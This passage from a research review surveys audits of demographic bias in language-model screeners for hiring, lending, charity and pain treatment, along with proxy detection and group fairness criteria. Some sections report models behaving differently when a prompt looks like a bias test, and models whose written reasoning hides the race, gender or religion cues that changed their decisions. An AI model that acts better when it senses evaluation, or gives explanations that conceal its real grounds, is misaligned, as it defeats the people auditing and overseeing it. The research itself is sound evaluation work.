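In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pay gap in five older models. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average salary estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions, whether the instructions described the model as an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. Differences by race were less consistent.

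But the male and female versions also differed in their descriptions, which might call a man "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions the same descriptions in a subset of 300 résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women for interviews, so a screener could help women get interviews and then recommend paying them less.

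Results can differ again in tasks that involve no decision. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose which of two first names belonged in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to prefer White names, though the results depended heavily on the sentence. This preference may not carry over to decisions about people.

### Charity appeals, and an attempt to repeat the result

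Lukk tested whether question format alone could reverse the direction of bias. Fourteen models evaluated invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on real GoFundMe campaigns. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. Hispanic and Asian names had slightly smaller advantages. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian names placed 0.067 of a position below White names, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic names placed 0.044 below, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and Black names placed about as high as White names.

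All these effects are small, and the reason for the hardship mattered much more. When the models divided $10,000 among several people, those in need because of outside events, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused their hardship.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each field and format, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

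The interval for the main test is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the separate results for each format are more useful.

In hiring, lending and triage, the study's ratings rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's 0.09 points, though only narrowly in hiring. A smaller advantage remains possible. The estimated advantage was 0.047 points in hiring, about half the size of Lukk's, and 0.045 in lending. The interval for lending ran from 0.016 to 0.074, so a slight preference may well exist there. The estimate for triage was practically zero.

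Vohra and Ravikiran can rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black job applicants, but only because they added a large batch of tests after seeing their first results. Their tests could not reliably detect penalties smaller than 0.132 positions in lending rankings or 0.232 in triage rankings, so a penalty as large as the 0.067 positions that Lukk reported could exist in either field. Lukk found that penalty for Asian names among people asking for charity. The enlarged hiring test compared Black names with White ones, so it does not show whether Asian job applicants face the same penalty.

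For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points (interval −0.5 to 0.2). These five models are therefore very unlikely to have an average gap of 3 points on these applications, like the one Gao and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

List order had the largest effect on the rankings. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The data are too imprecise to establish that order matters more than race or sex, but they suggest it matters at least as much.

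Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals through their own five models. Black names again did better in ratings and Asian names worse in rankings, but neither result was statistically significant. This hints that something about the charity appeals produced the reversal. The ranking method could also explain it, because Vohra and Ravikiran let the models declare ties in their hiring, lending and triage tests. They also used only 12 applications per field and did not check whether the models associated the names with the intended groups, so a weak signal could have hidden some effects.

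*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate's résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A Claude model scored a strong résumé for a human resources job higher with a man's or a woman's name than with none. An audit that used only one of these résumés could easily have been misleading about the effect of names.

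### Pain treatment

There is good reason to look for bias in medical models. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Participants who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. GPT-2 and GPT-3, both long superseded, also recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and gender.

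Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models in 24 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 50 clinician-written cases from the existing Q-Pain dataset and six of their own. Each case either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, although the Q-Pain cases kept pronouns that revealed sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole set.

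The evidence is strong for pain ratings, where every difference in the Q-Pain cases was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point on the 0–10 scale. It is less certain for opioid decisions, where the margin would have to be about 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often the models offered an opioid. An earlier, smaller study by Young and Matthews, with only the six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Some models also offered opioids to nearly everyone. Nine of the 17 configurations that ran the Q-Pain cases offered the White man one at least 95 percent of the time, which left almost no room for another patient to be offered one more often.

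Six differences remained under a less strict correction applied within each model. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men when its reasoning was on. Tamkin and colleagues had also found larger racial effects from explicit labels than from names. Young and Matthews suggest that training may teach models to take special care when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

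The recommended dose depended far more on which model a hospital used than on who the patient was. For the same White man, one model recommended the high dose in 6 percent of responses and another in 93 percent.

### Realistic hiring instructions

Vohra and Ravikiran, like Young and Matthews, used short prompts with little background. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) argue that such tests can miss bias that appears when prompts are more like a real employer's.

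One audit used real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Language models decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions seemed to work in this simple setting. The racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in the four open models and close to zero in the commercial ones.

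Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

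The largest gaps reached 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. To test whether Meta's references to diversity, such as "people from all backgrounds", were responsible, Karvonen and Marks removed them, and the gaps stayed about the same. The instructions against bias remained, however, and may have helped push the decisions towards Black and female candidates.

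A college affiliation could have the same effect as a name. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. When the prompt included Meta's details, the open models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

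Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also examined a test in which Claude 4 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning included no acknowledgment of this.

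### Removing race and gender inside the model

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They did this in three steps:

1. They ran the invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues through the model and averaged its activations for Black and for White people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction, u, associated with race.
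2. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
3. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. If the average position were 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, the edit would set every activation's position to 2 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made the same kind of edit for gender, at every layer of the model.

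The edit reduced all the gaps to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the race direction came from scenarios unrelated to them. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to race, since Howard and Georgetown may also differ in prestige or academic focus. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 1 point or less in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B.

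The method requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on the open models. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet generally doesn't have that access.

The models they tested are no longer current, and their prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description. The newer models Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no comparable gaps, but the pair's prompts had no company description or limit on how many candidates to accept, so the two results do not conflict. A company's name and location may not be enough to cause a large gap. Gao and colleagues included both in every prompt, and no model in their audit had a racial gap of much more than 3 points. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of job postings can also trigger bias in six open models.

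### Whether models recognise a test

Models may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test of bias. The most striking evidence comes from Lukk's study, in which models divided $10,000 among several people asking for money. When the appeals were identical and only the names suggested different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, doing so in only about a third of cases. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each person a different story and balancing the stories across racial groups over many prompts. In this version, the typical model split the money equally only 2 percent of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

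Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation can only add to the figure, and unequal splits allow more random variation than equal ones. *AgentFairBench* similarly warns that, even with no bias, the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups will be about 2.25 times the typical difference between two runs, because there are more groups.

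Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognised an audit, the prompts may have resembled bias tests in the models' training data, or it may be right to treat people equally when only their names differ. Lukk points out that the models almost never split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of hardship, which suggests a special response to race and gender. But the cause of someone's hardship, unlike their name, is a plausible reason to give them more or less money.

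Vohra and Ravikiran found that models were just as likely to rate two otherwise identical applications as tied when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed as when the names suggested different races, so models can treat applications equally without being especially cautious about race.

They also showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each was for, first with a list of options and then as an open question. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models identified as tests of fairness or bias.

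| Request | List of options | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from different racial groups | 100 | 89 |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100 | 89 |
| Different applications, names from different racial groups | 70 | 2 |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74 | 5 |
| One application | 10 to 96, depending on the model | 0 |

The models chose "fairness" for 74 percent of the rankings in which every name came from the same group, so the list of options evidently encouraged that answer. The open question is more informative, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. In their answers to that question, models nearly always identified the test when the applications were identical and almost never when it was disguised. They also labelled the hobby comparisons as bias tests, so the ties could still be a response to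 being tested.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap in the disguised rankings or the single applications, where a strong bias should have appeared if recognition of the test were hiding it. Recognition could still help explain Karvonen and Marks's results, because adding a company's details makes a prompt look less like a test. However, they did not ask the models what the prompts were for, and the bias that emerged favoured Black and female candidates. One might instead expect good behaviour during a test to conceal the older prejudice against these groups.

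Task and instructions are better supported than model age as explanations for the differing results, because researchers have varied both while keeping the model the same. GPT-4o disadvantaged Black names when Salinas and colleagues asked it for prices and predictions, but favoured Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks gave it Meta's company details and asked whom to interview. Comparisons between older and newer models are harder to interpret because size, developer and training all change at once.

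### Commercial screening products

Nearly all these audits tested general-purpose models with instructions the researchers had written. There is much less public evidence about the products employers buy. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's", and a survey from the same year that found little bias testing among suppliers of hiring software. Both predate the use of large language models in hiring.

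A vendor cannot rely on a published audit of the model its product uses, because the product adds its own instructions and each employer may add a company description, a job advertisement and a limit on how many people to interview. Karvonen and Marks found that details like these could turn a gap of 2 points into one of 11, so the vendor needs to test the product with the text its customers use.

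## Proxies other than names, and how to detect them

A classifier that ignores names may still respond to other details that suggest an applicant's race or sex. Researchers define such proxies in at least three ways, and an input that counts as a proxy under one definition may not count under another.

### Three definitions

Under the broadest definition, a proxy is any input that helps predict the protected attribute, which includes almost everything on an application. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that with enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected attribute, so banning all such inputs would rule out most machine-learned models.

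Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal diagram instead. For them, a proxy is an observable consequence of the protected attribute that, in the auditor's judgment, should not affect the decision. A classifier is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

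Here R is the classifier's output, and "do" means setting the proxy to a value and letting the consequences follow. A resolving variable is a consequence of the attribute that may legitimately affect the decision, such as choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case. An auditor can treat every causal route from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, or allow every route except those through a named proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that data alone cannot generally show whether resolving variables justify a classifier's dependence on the attribute, because different causal diagrams can produce identical data.

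Datta and colleagues define proxies by use. They look inside the classifier for any part of the calculation that is closely associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. They measure the association between a component X and an attribute Z as

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the chance that a decision changes when the component's value is replaced with that of another randomly chosen person.

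One example is a bank that lends in four postcodes, two mostly White and two mostly Black. If it approves only people from the mostly White postcodes, it uses postcode as a proxy for race. It would still use postcode, but not as a proxy, if it approved people from one mostly White postcode and one mostly Black one. The bank could also disguise the first policy by offering loans to people who had shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Race and approval would then be unrelated in its records, even though it would still use postcodes to identify race.

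The table applies the definitions to four inputs.

| Input | Predicts the attribute | Causal definition | Definition by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Yes, where housing is segregated | A proxy, unless the job requires living nearby | A proxy only if the classifier groups postcodes in a way that tracks race |
| Historically Black college | Yes, for those who attended one | Depends on whether college is fair evidence of training | Often not a proxy, because most Black applicants did not attend one |
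| Career gap | Somewhat, since more women take breaks to raise children | Depends on whether a break affects the work | A proxy if the classifier penalises gaps and the association is strong enough |
| Fluent Spanish, for a job with Spanish-speaking patients | Yes | A resolving variable | A proxy, but one that a reviewer could accept |

The definition by use can miss a proxy that applies to only a small part of a group, such as attendance at a historically Black college. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are Black, and that 20 of them and nobody else attended such a college. Attendance identifies those 20 applicants' race with certainty, but its association with race is only 0.06 because the other 180 Black applicants went elsewhere. An auditor who looked only for strong associations could miss a classifier that rejected all 20.

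### Why deleting names and attributes is not enough

Several inputs that are each weakly related to a protected attribute can together predict it well. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, that men are twice as likely as women to list each of five hobbies, and that within each sex, listing one hobby is unrelated to listing the others. An applicant who lists all five is then 32 times as likely to be a man as a woman.

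Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, observed this accumulation in anonymous résumés written for 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to identify each applicant's sex and ethnicity. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. For sex, the score was 0.47 with only languages listed, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The model identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. The details were deliberately stereotypical, with baking listed for women and building custom PCs listed for men, so real résumés would probably reveal less.

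Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Beyond the Name* that deleting a résumé's language field does not prevent models from inferring the applicant's background. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing only English, and varied a final section on community work and interests. They asked nine open models to name the applicant's background or answer that they could not tell. When the section contained explicit references, every model named the intended group every time. With the faintest hints, individual models' success rates ranged from 9 to 69 percent.

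The two studies differ on whether this knowledge affects decisions. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each résumé with a version that omitted the added details. Averaged across models, the best-treated group won about 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men did best, and those with details typical of Indian and Malay applicants did worst. In a smaller test with four models, the version listing a Chinese language won most often, even when nothing else differed and no job required a language. Chen and Xiao, by contrast, found that any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point suitability scale. In their shortlisting test, most models shortlisted everyone, so that test could have missed a preference. The studies covered different countries, models and cues, any of which might explain the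 difference in results.

The response format also affected the measured disparity. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties in direct comparisons, the impact ratio for minority résumés against Anglo ones appeared to be 0.39, but the models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

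When a language model writes a résumé, its wording can reveal the applicant's gender even after the name is removed. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models 30 anonymous German job profiles, each paired with 40 names, and requesting a résumé for every pair. The researchers then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple word-counting classifier still correctly identified whether the original name was a man's or a woman's 83 percent of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 88 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

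The clearest clue was the word for "specialist". The models more often used the neutral *Fachkraft* for women, while GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* for men. The researchers had merged the two gendered forms but left *Fachkraft* separate. Merging all three would probably remove part of the leak, but somebody has to discover the pattern first. The same method could barely distinguish German from Turkish names.

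### Dialect

The way an applicant writes can also affect a classifier. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with matched guise probing. They showed language models a text in African American English or in standard American English and asked what its writer was like. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". No prompt mentioned race. In some tests the two texts had the same meaning, and in others they were unrelated, because dialect and subject matter tend to go together in real writing.

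The twelve models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, associated the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". They were less likely to match its speakers with jobs, especially jobs that require a degree, such as professor or psychologist. In hypothetical trials, they were more likely to convict speakers of the dialect and to sentence them to death. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved the models' output about race without removing the prejudice against the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

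Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models rated writers of African American English as less hireable, significantly so in 14. All 19 also rated the texts as significantly less professional in tone. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares the two versions directly than when it rates each alone, so a tool that ranks applicants against one another may be more prone to this bias.

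How developers build models may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters disproportionately remove African American English from training data. It also cites a study that found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give the dialect lower scores.

Most of this evidence comes from tweets, and few people write résumés in the same style. Dialect is more likely to matter where software assesses interview transcripts, chat messages or social media posts. A classifier can also penalise the dialect without inferring anyone's race, as OLMo2 seemed to do in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues. Dialect is still a statistical proxy for race in that case, because the penalty falls mainly on Black applicants.

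### Predicting the attribute from the inputs

To test for leakage, an auditor needs past applications and the group each applicant belonged to. The auditor removes the protected attribute, trains a model to predict it from everything else, and tests that model on applicants it has not seen. The auditor then has to compare the result with the best guess possible without the inputs.

Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, ran this test on Adult, a collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers often use it to imitate loan or hiring decisions. After deleting sex and marital status, the team could still identify a person's sex about 85 percent of the time. When they also deleted age, race and every input strongly correlated with a protected attribute, accuracy fell to about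 75 percent. That is only about 7 points better than always guessing "man", since 68 percent of the people were men.

If an auditor's model can predict the protected attribute from a classifier's inputs, the classifier could infer the attribute too, but this doesn't show that it does. The prediction may also fail only because the auditor's model was too simple to find the pattern.

### Changing an input

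An auditor can test whether a classifier uses a suspected proxy by changing the proxy and measuring the shift in output. The procedure is the same as for names, including the noise floor and control swaps. Karvonen and Marks ran this kind of test with college affiliations.

Proxies are harder than names to change without changing other relevant information. A new postcode, for example, may imply a longer commute. The auditor should also try changing several proxies together. If a classifier gives a bonus to anyone who has either of two typically male hobbies, removing one from a résumé that lists both will not change the score.

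Deleting a proxy can also mislead, because the deletion itself may change the classifier's output. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between a résumé with an interests section and the same résumé without one, the models chose the version with the section about 59 to 65 percent of the time, whatever group the section suggested. Replacing the proxy with neutral text of similar length gives a better comparison.

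An auditor with access to the classifier's code can search it directly for proxies. Datta and colleagues' program tests every component of a simple model, such as a decision tree, and lists those that exceed chosen limits for both association and influence. In a tree trained on the Adult data without the sex column, it flagged the first question, about relationship status, whose possible answers included "husband" and "wife". The method can miss a proxy spread over many components that each have little influence, and Datta and colleagues had not extended it to large neural networks.

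### Changes that would reverse a rejection

Cornacchia and colleagues, at two universities in Bari, combine prediction with changes to the inputs. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning*, illustrate the idea with a woman whose loan application is rejected. The method has four steps:

1. Train a separate model to predict applicants' sex from the inputs the lender uses.
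2. Alter the rejected application, for example by raising the income or shortening the loan, until the lender's classifier approves it.
3. Check whether the sex model now identifies the altered applicant as a man.
4. Repeat this for many rejected women and men, and compare how often the predicted sex changes.

On the Adult data, the team generated 100 approved versions of each rejected person. For seven ordinary classifiers trained without sex or marital status, the sex model classified 77 to 81 percent of the approved versions of women as men, but only 7 to 10 percent of the approved versions of men as women.

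Also deleting the correlated inputs narrowed this difference for some classifiers but widened it from 71 to 92 percentage points for a neural network. Yet the same network had the smallest gap between men and women in the share of high-income people it correctly accepted.

The method can also identify which changes shift the predicted sex. In the reduced Adult data, longer working hours and more education shifted the prediction toward male, and clerical work shifted it away from male. But hours and education also help to predict income for legitimate reasons. Any accurate classifier would tend to approve people with more of both, so its approved applicants would look more male even if it made no improper use of sex. The test is therefore better at finding inputs to investigate than at proving discrimination. It also depends on how accurately the sex model predicts sex. On a small German credit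 dataset where that model was less accurate, two classifiers produced no changes for women.

### Auditing one decision at a time

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to find the individual applicants whom a biased system has harmed. The auditor scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with the protected attributes and their proxies set to the values of the advantaged group. If the decision changes, the audit flags it for human review.

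Barach tried this on the Adult data and on COMPAS, a dataset about a risk score used in US criminal courts. In the Adult test, 8.0 percent of decisions changed. Only 0.9 percent were rejections that became acceptances, which Barach calls harmed decisions. Reviewing the 5 percent of cases with the largest change in score would find 55 percent of these harmed decisions, compared with 6 percent if reviewers picked people from disadvantaged groups.

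These figures are limited evidence about hiring software. Neither dataset contains hiring decisions, and Barach trained both classifiers with race as a direct input, along with sex and an indicator of age over 40 for Adult. The audit then changed those same inputs, which is much easier than finding an unknown proxy in a vendor's product. Barach also defines a biased decision as one that changes when these inputs are reset, and the audit finds biased decisions by resetting them, so its success is partly guaranteed.

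The other 7 percent or so of decisions went from acceptance to rejection when people received the supposedly advantaged values. This may be because the audit treats being over 40 as a disadvantage, although older people in census data often earn more. An auditor has to check which value the classifier favours before choosing a baseline.

### Searching for unexpected proxies

All the methods so far require either a suspected input or records of applicants' groups. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for inputs to suspect. Its method needs only black-box access and looks for influences on a language model that are not stated in its written reasoning.

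Their system sorts the applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions on them, and suggests characteristics that might affect those decisions. For each characteristic, it writes instructions for making two versions of an application, one with more of the characteristic and one with less. Another model rejects characteristics whose two versions also differ in other ways. This step removed 42 percent of the candidates.

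The system then tests the surviving characteristics on growing samples of applications, using McNemar's test with a correction for the number of characteristics. Checking the results repeatedly would normally increase the risk of a false alarm, so the early thresholds are much stricter:

threshold = 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here t is the share of the data used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the critical value for the final test. For a single characteristic tested at the 5 percent level, the p-value must be below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data, 0.006 after half and 0.05 at the end. The system also stops testing a characteristic once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1 percent. Early stopping cost about a third less than testing everything in full.

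Finally, the system discards any characteristic that the model cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one loan application, adding a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model never mentioned religion, but called the same level of debt a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, they used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study and rediscovered its main results. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by 3 to 5 percentage points, which was less than in the original study. In all three tasks, every gender effect they reported favoured women and every racial effect favoured minority applicants.

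The new findings mostly concerned language. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate for job applicants was 4.0 percentage points higher when their résumés showed greater ability in Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. A follow-up suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language. Two Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and the Gemma models also favoured formal writing. These effects did not consistently appear in the other tasks.

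The system can find only the biases that its first model suggests. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted hidden biases in a model, the system detected 85 percent of them. The confidence intervals for a third of the biases it reported in the main tests included zero, so an auditor should confirm the smaller effects on new applications. The system also discards characteristics that the audited model mentions, but a discrimination audit should keep them, because a model that states a bias can still act on it. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions largely because it discussed race and sex openly, sometimes as an argument for admitting someone.

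### When a relevant input correlates with race

An employer can reasonably argue that a useful predictor may be legitimate even if it correlates with race or sex. A clinic with Spanish-speaking patients needs staff who speak Spanish, even if this favours Hispanic applicants. Datta and colleagues accept this and let human reviewers decide which proxies are acceptable. In one of their examples, a credit model relied on whether applicants were jobless. Joblessness was more closely associated with sex than the model's decisions were, but a lender has an obvious reason to ask about it.

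The objection also affects how much of a gap an auditor can attribute to discrimination. When Barach reversed every flagged decision in the Adult data, women's impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still well below parity. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education, working hours and other inputs labelled as merit, which also correlate with sex. That label does not establish that the inputs are relevant to a particular job.

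A common objection to using a relevant input is that it may still be unnecessary, because another could predict as well and exclude fewer people. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for jobs where, as Datta and colleagues note, it had little to do with competence. A short test of the work itself would have been more relevant. Similarly, an employer worried that people returning from a career break have outdated skills could test those skills instead of counting the months away.

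Cornacchia and colleagues' comparison of ten classifiers gives mixed evidence on whether such an alternative exists. On the Adult data, the most accurate classifier was right 87.0 percent of the time and accepted high-earning men and women at rates 6.4 points apart. A random forest with no fairness adjustment was right 85.3 percent of the time, with a gap of 2.2 points. The test data included only about 160 high-earning women, so gaps this small are uncertain. Two methods designed to reduce bias had gaps of 14 and 25 points. On a dataset about violent crime, the classifier with the smallest gap was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the most accurate ones.

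Once an auditor has shown that a hiring classifier penalises career gaps, the next step is to retrain it without that input and compare the two versions' impact ratios and accuracy in predicting job success. If accuracy falls from 72.0 to 71.8 percent and women's impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.88, the penalty is hard to defend. A typing test is much easier to defend if removing it lowers accuracy from 72 to 61 percent and barely changes the ratio. An auditor with only black-box access cannot make this comparison, because it requires the training data and job performance records.

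Those records can contain the same bias. If supervisors gave mothers lower ratings for equal work, career gaps would predict the ratings even if the gaps had no effect on performance. Counts of errors or completed tasks are better evidence than a supervisor's opinion. Employers also have such records only for people they hired, so the data may reveal little about the kinds of applicants the classifier has always rejected.

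## Group fairness criteria and why they conflict

An auditor with records of real applicants can compare how a classifier treats different groups. Researchers have proposed several criteria for this comparison, but a classifier that makes any mistakes generally cannot satisfy all of them when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who actually have the predicted outcome.

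Suppose a screener shortlists applicants from two groups of 1,000 each. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, meaning they would do the job well, compared with 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 300 | 120 |
| Unqualified and selected | 75 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 15% |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified who are selected) | 60% | 60% |
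| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who are selected) | 15% | 3.75% |
| Precision (share of the selected who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |

Qualified applicants are equally likely to be shortlisted in either group, and shortlisted applicants are equally likely to be qualified. But group B applicants are 0.40 times as likely as group A applicants to be shortlisted, and an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B.

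### The criteria

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, S is the classifier's score, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier selects the person, and Y = 1 means the person is qualified. Each criterion requires the quantity in the middle column to be the same for every group.

| Criterion | Must be equal across groups | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(Ŷ = 1 given G) | It selects fewer people from my group |
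| Equal true positive rates | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, G) | It turns away more of my group's qualified people |
| Equal false positive rates | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, G) | It makes more mistakes of this kind about my group |
| Equal precision | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, G) | Its recommendations are less reliable for one group |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, G), for every score s | The same score means different things |

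Whether a false positive hurts the person depends on the decision. An unqualified applicant gains from one, but a defendant whom a court wrongly rates as dangerous may go to jail.

The usual measure for comparing selection rates in US employment is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the 1978 guidelines on selection procedures (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these, has gone to the White House for review.

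The auditor also needs to check whether chance could explain the gap. For selection rates r₁ and r₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, with r as the overall rate, a common test uses

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. The screener's value is 11.4, so chance does not plausibly explain why it fails the four-fifths rule.

The ratio and the test can lead to different conclusions. If an employer selects 8 of 20 applicants from one group and 5 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.63 but z is only 1.0. With 10,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 50 and 47 percent, the ratio is 0.94 and z is 4.2. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a ratio above four fifths may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.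 The ratio can also obscure a large difference in failure rates when nearly everyone passes. Pass rates of 98 and 90 percent give a ratio of 0.92, although members of the second group fail five times as often.

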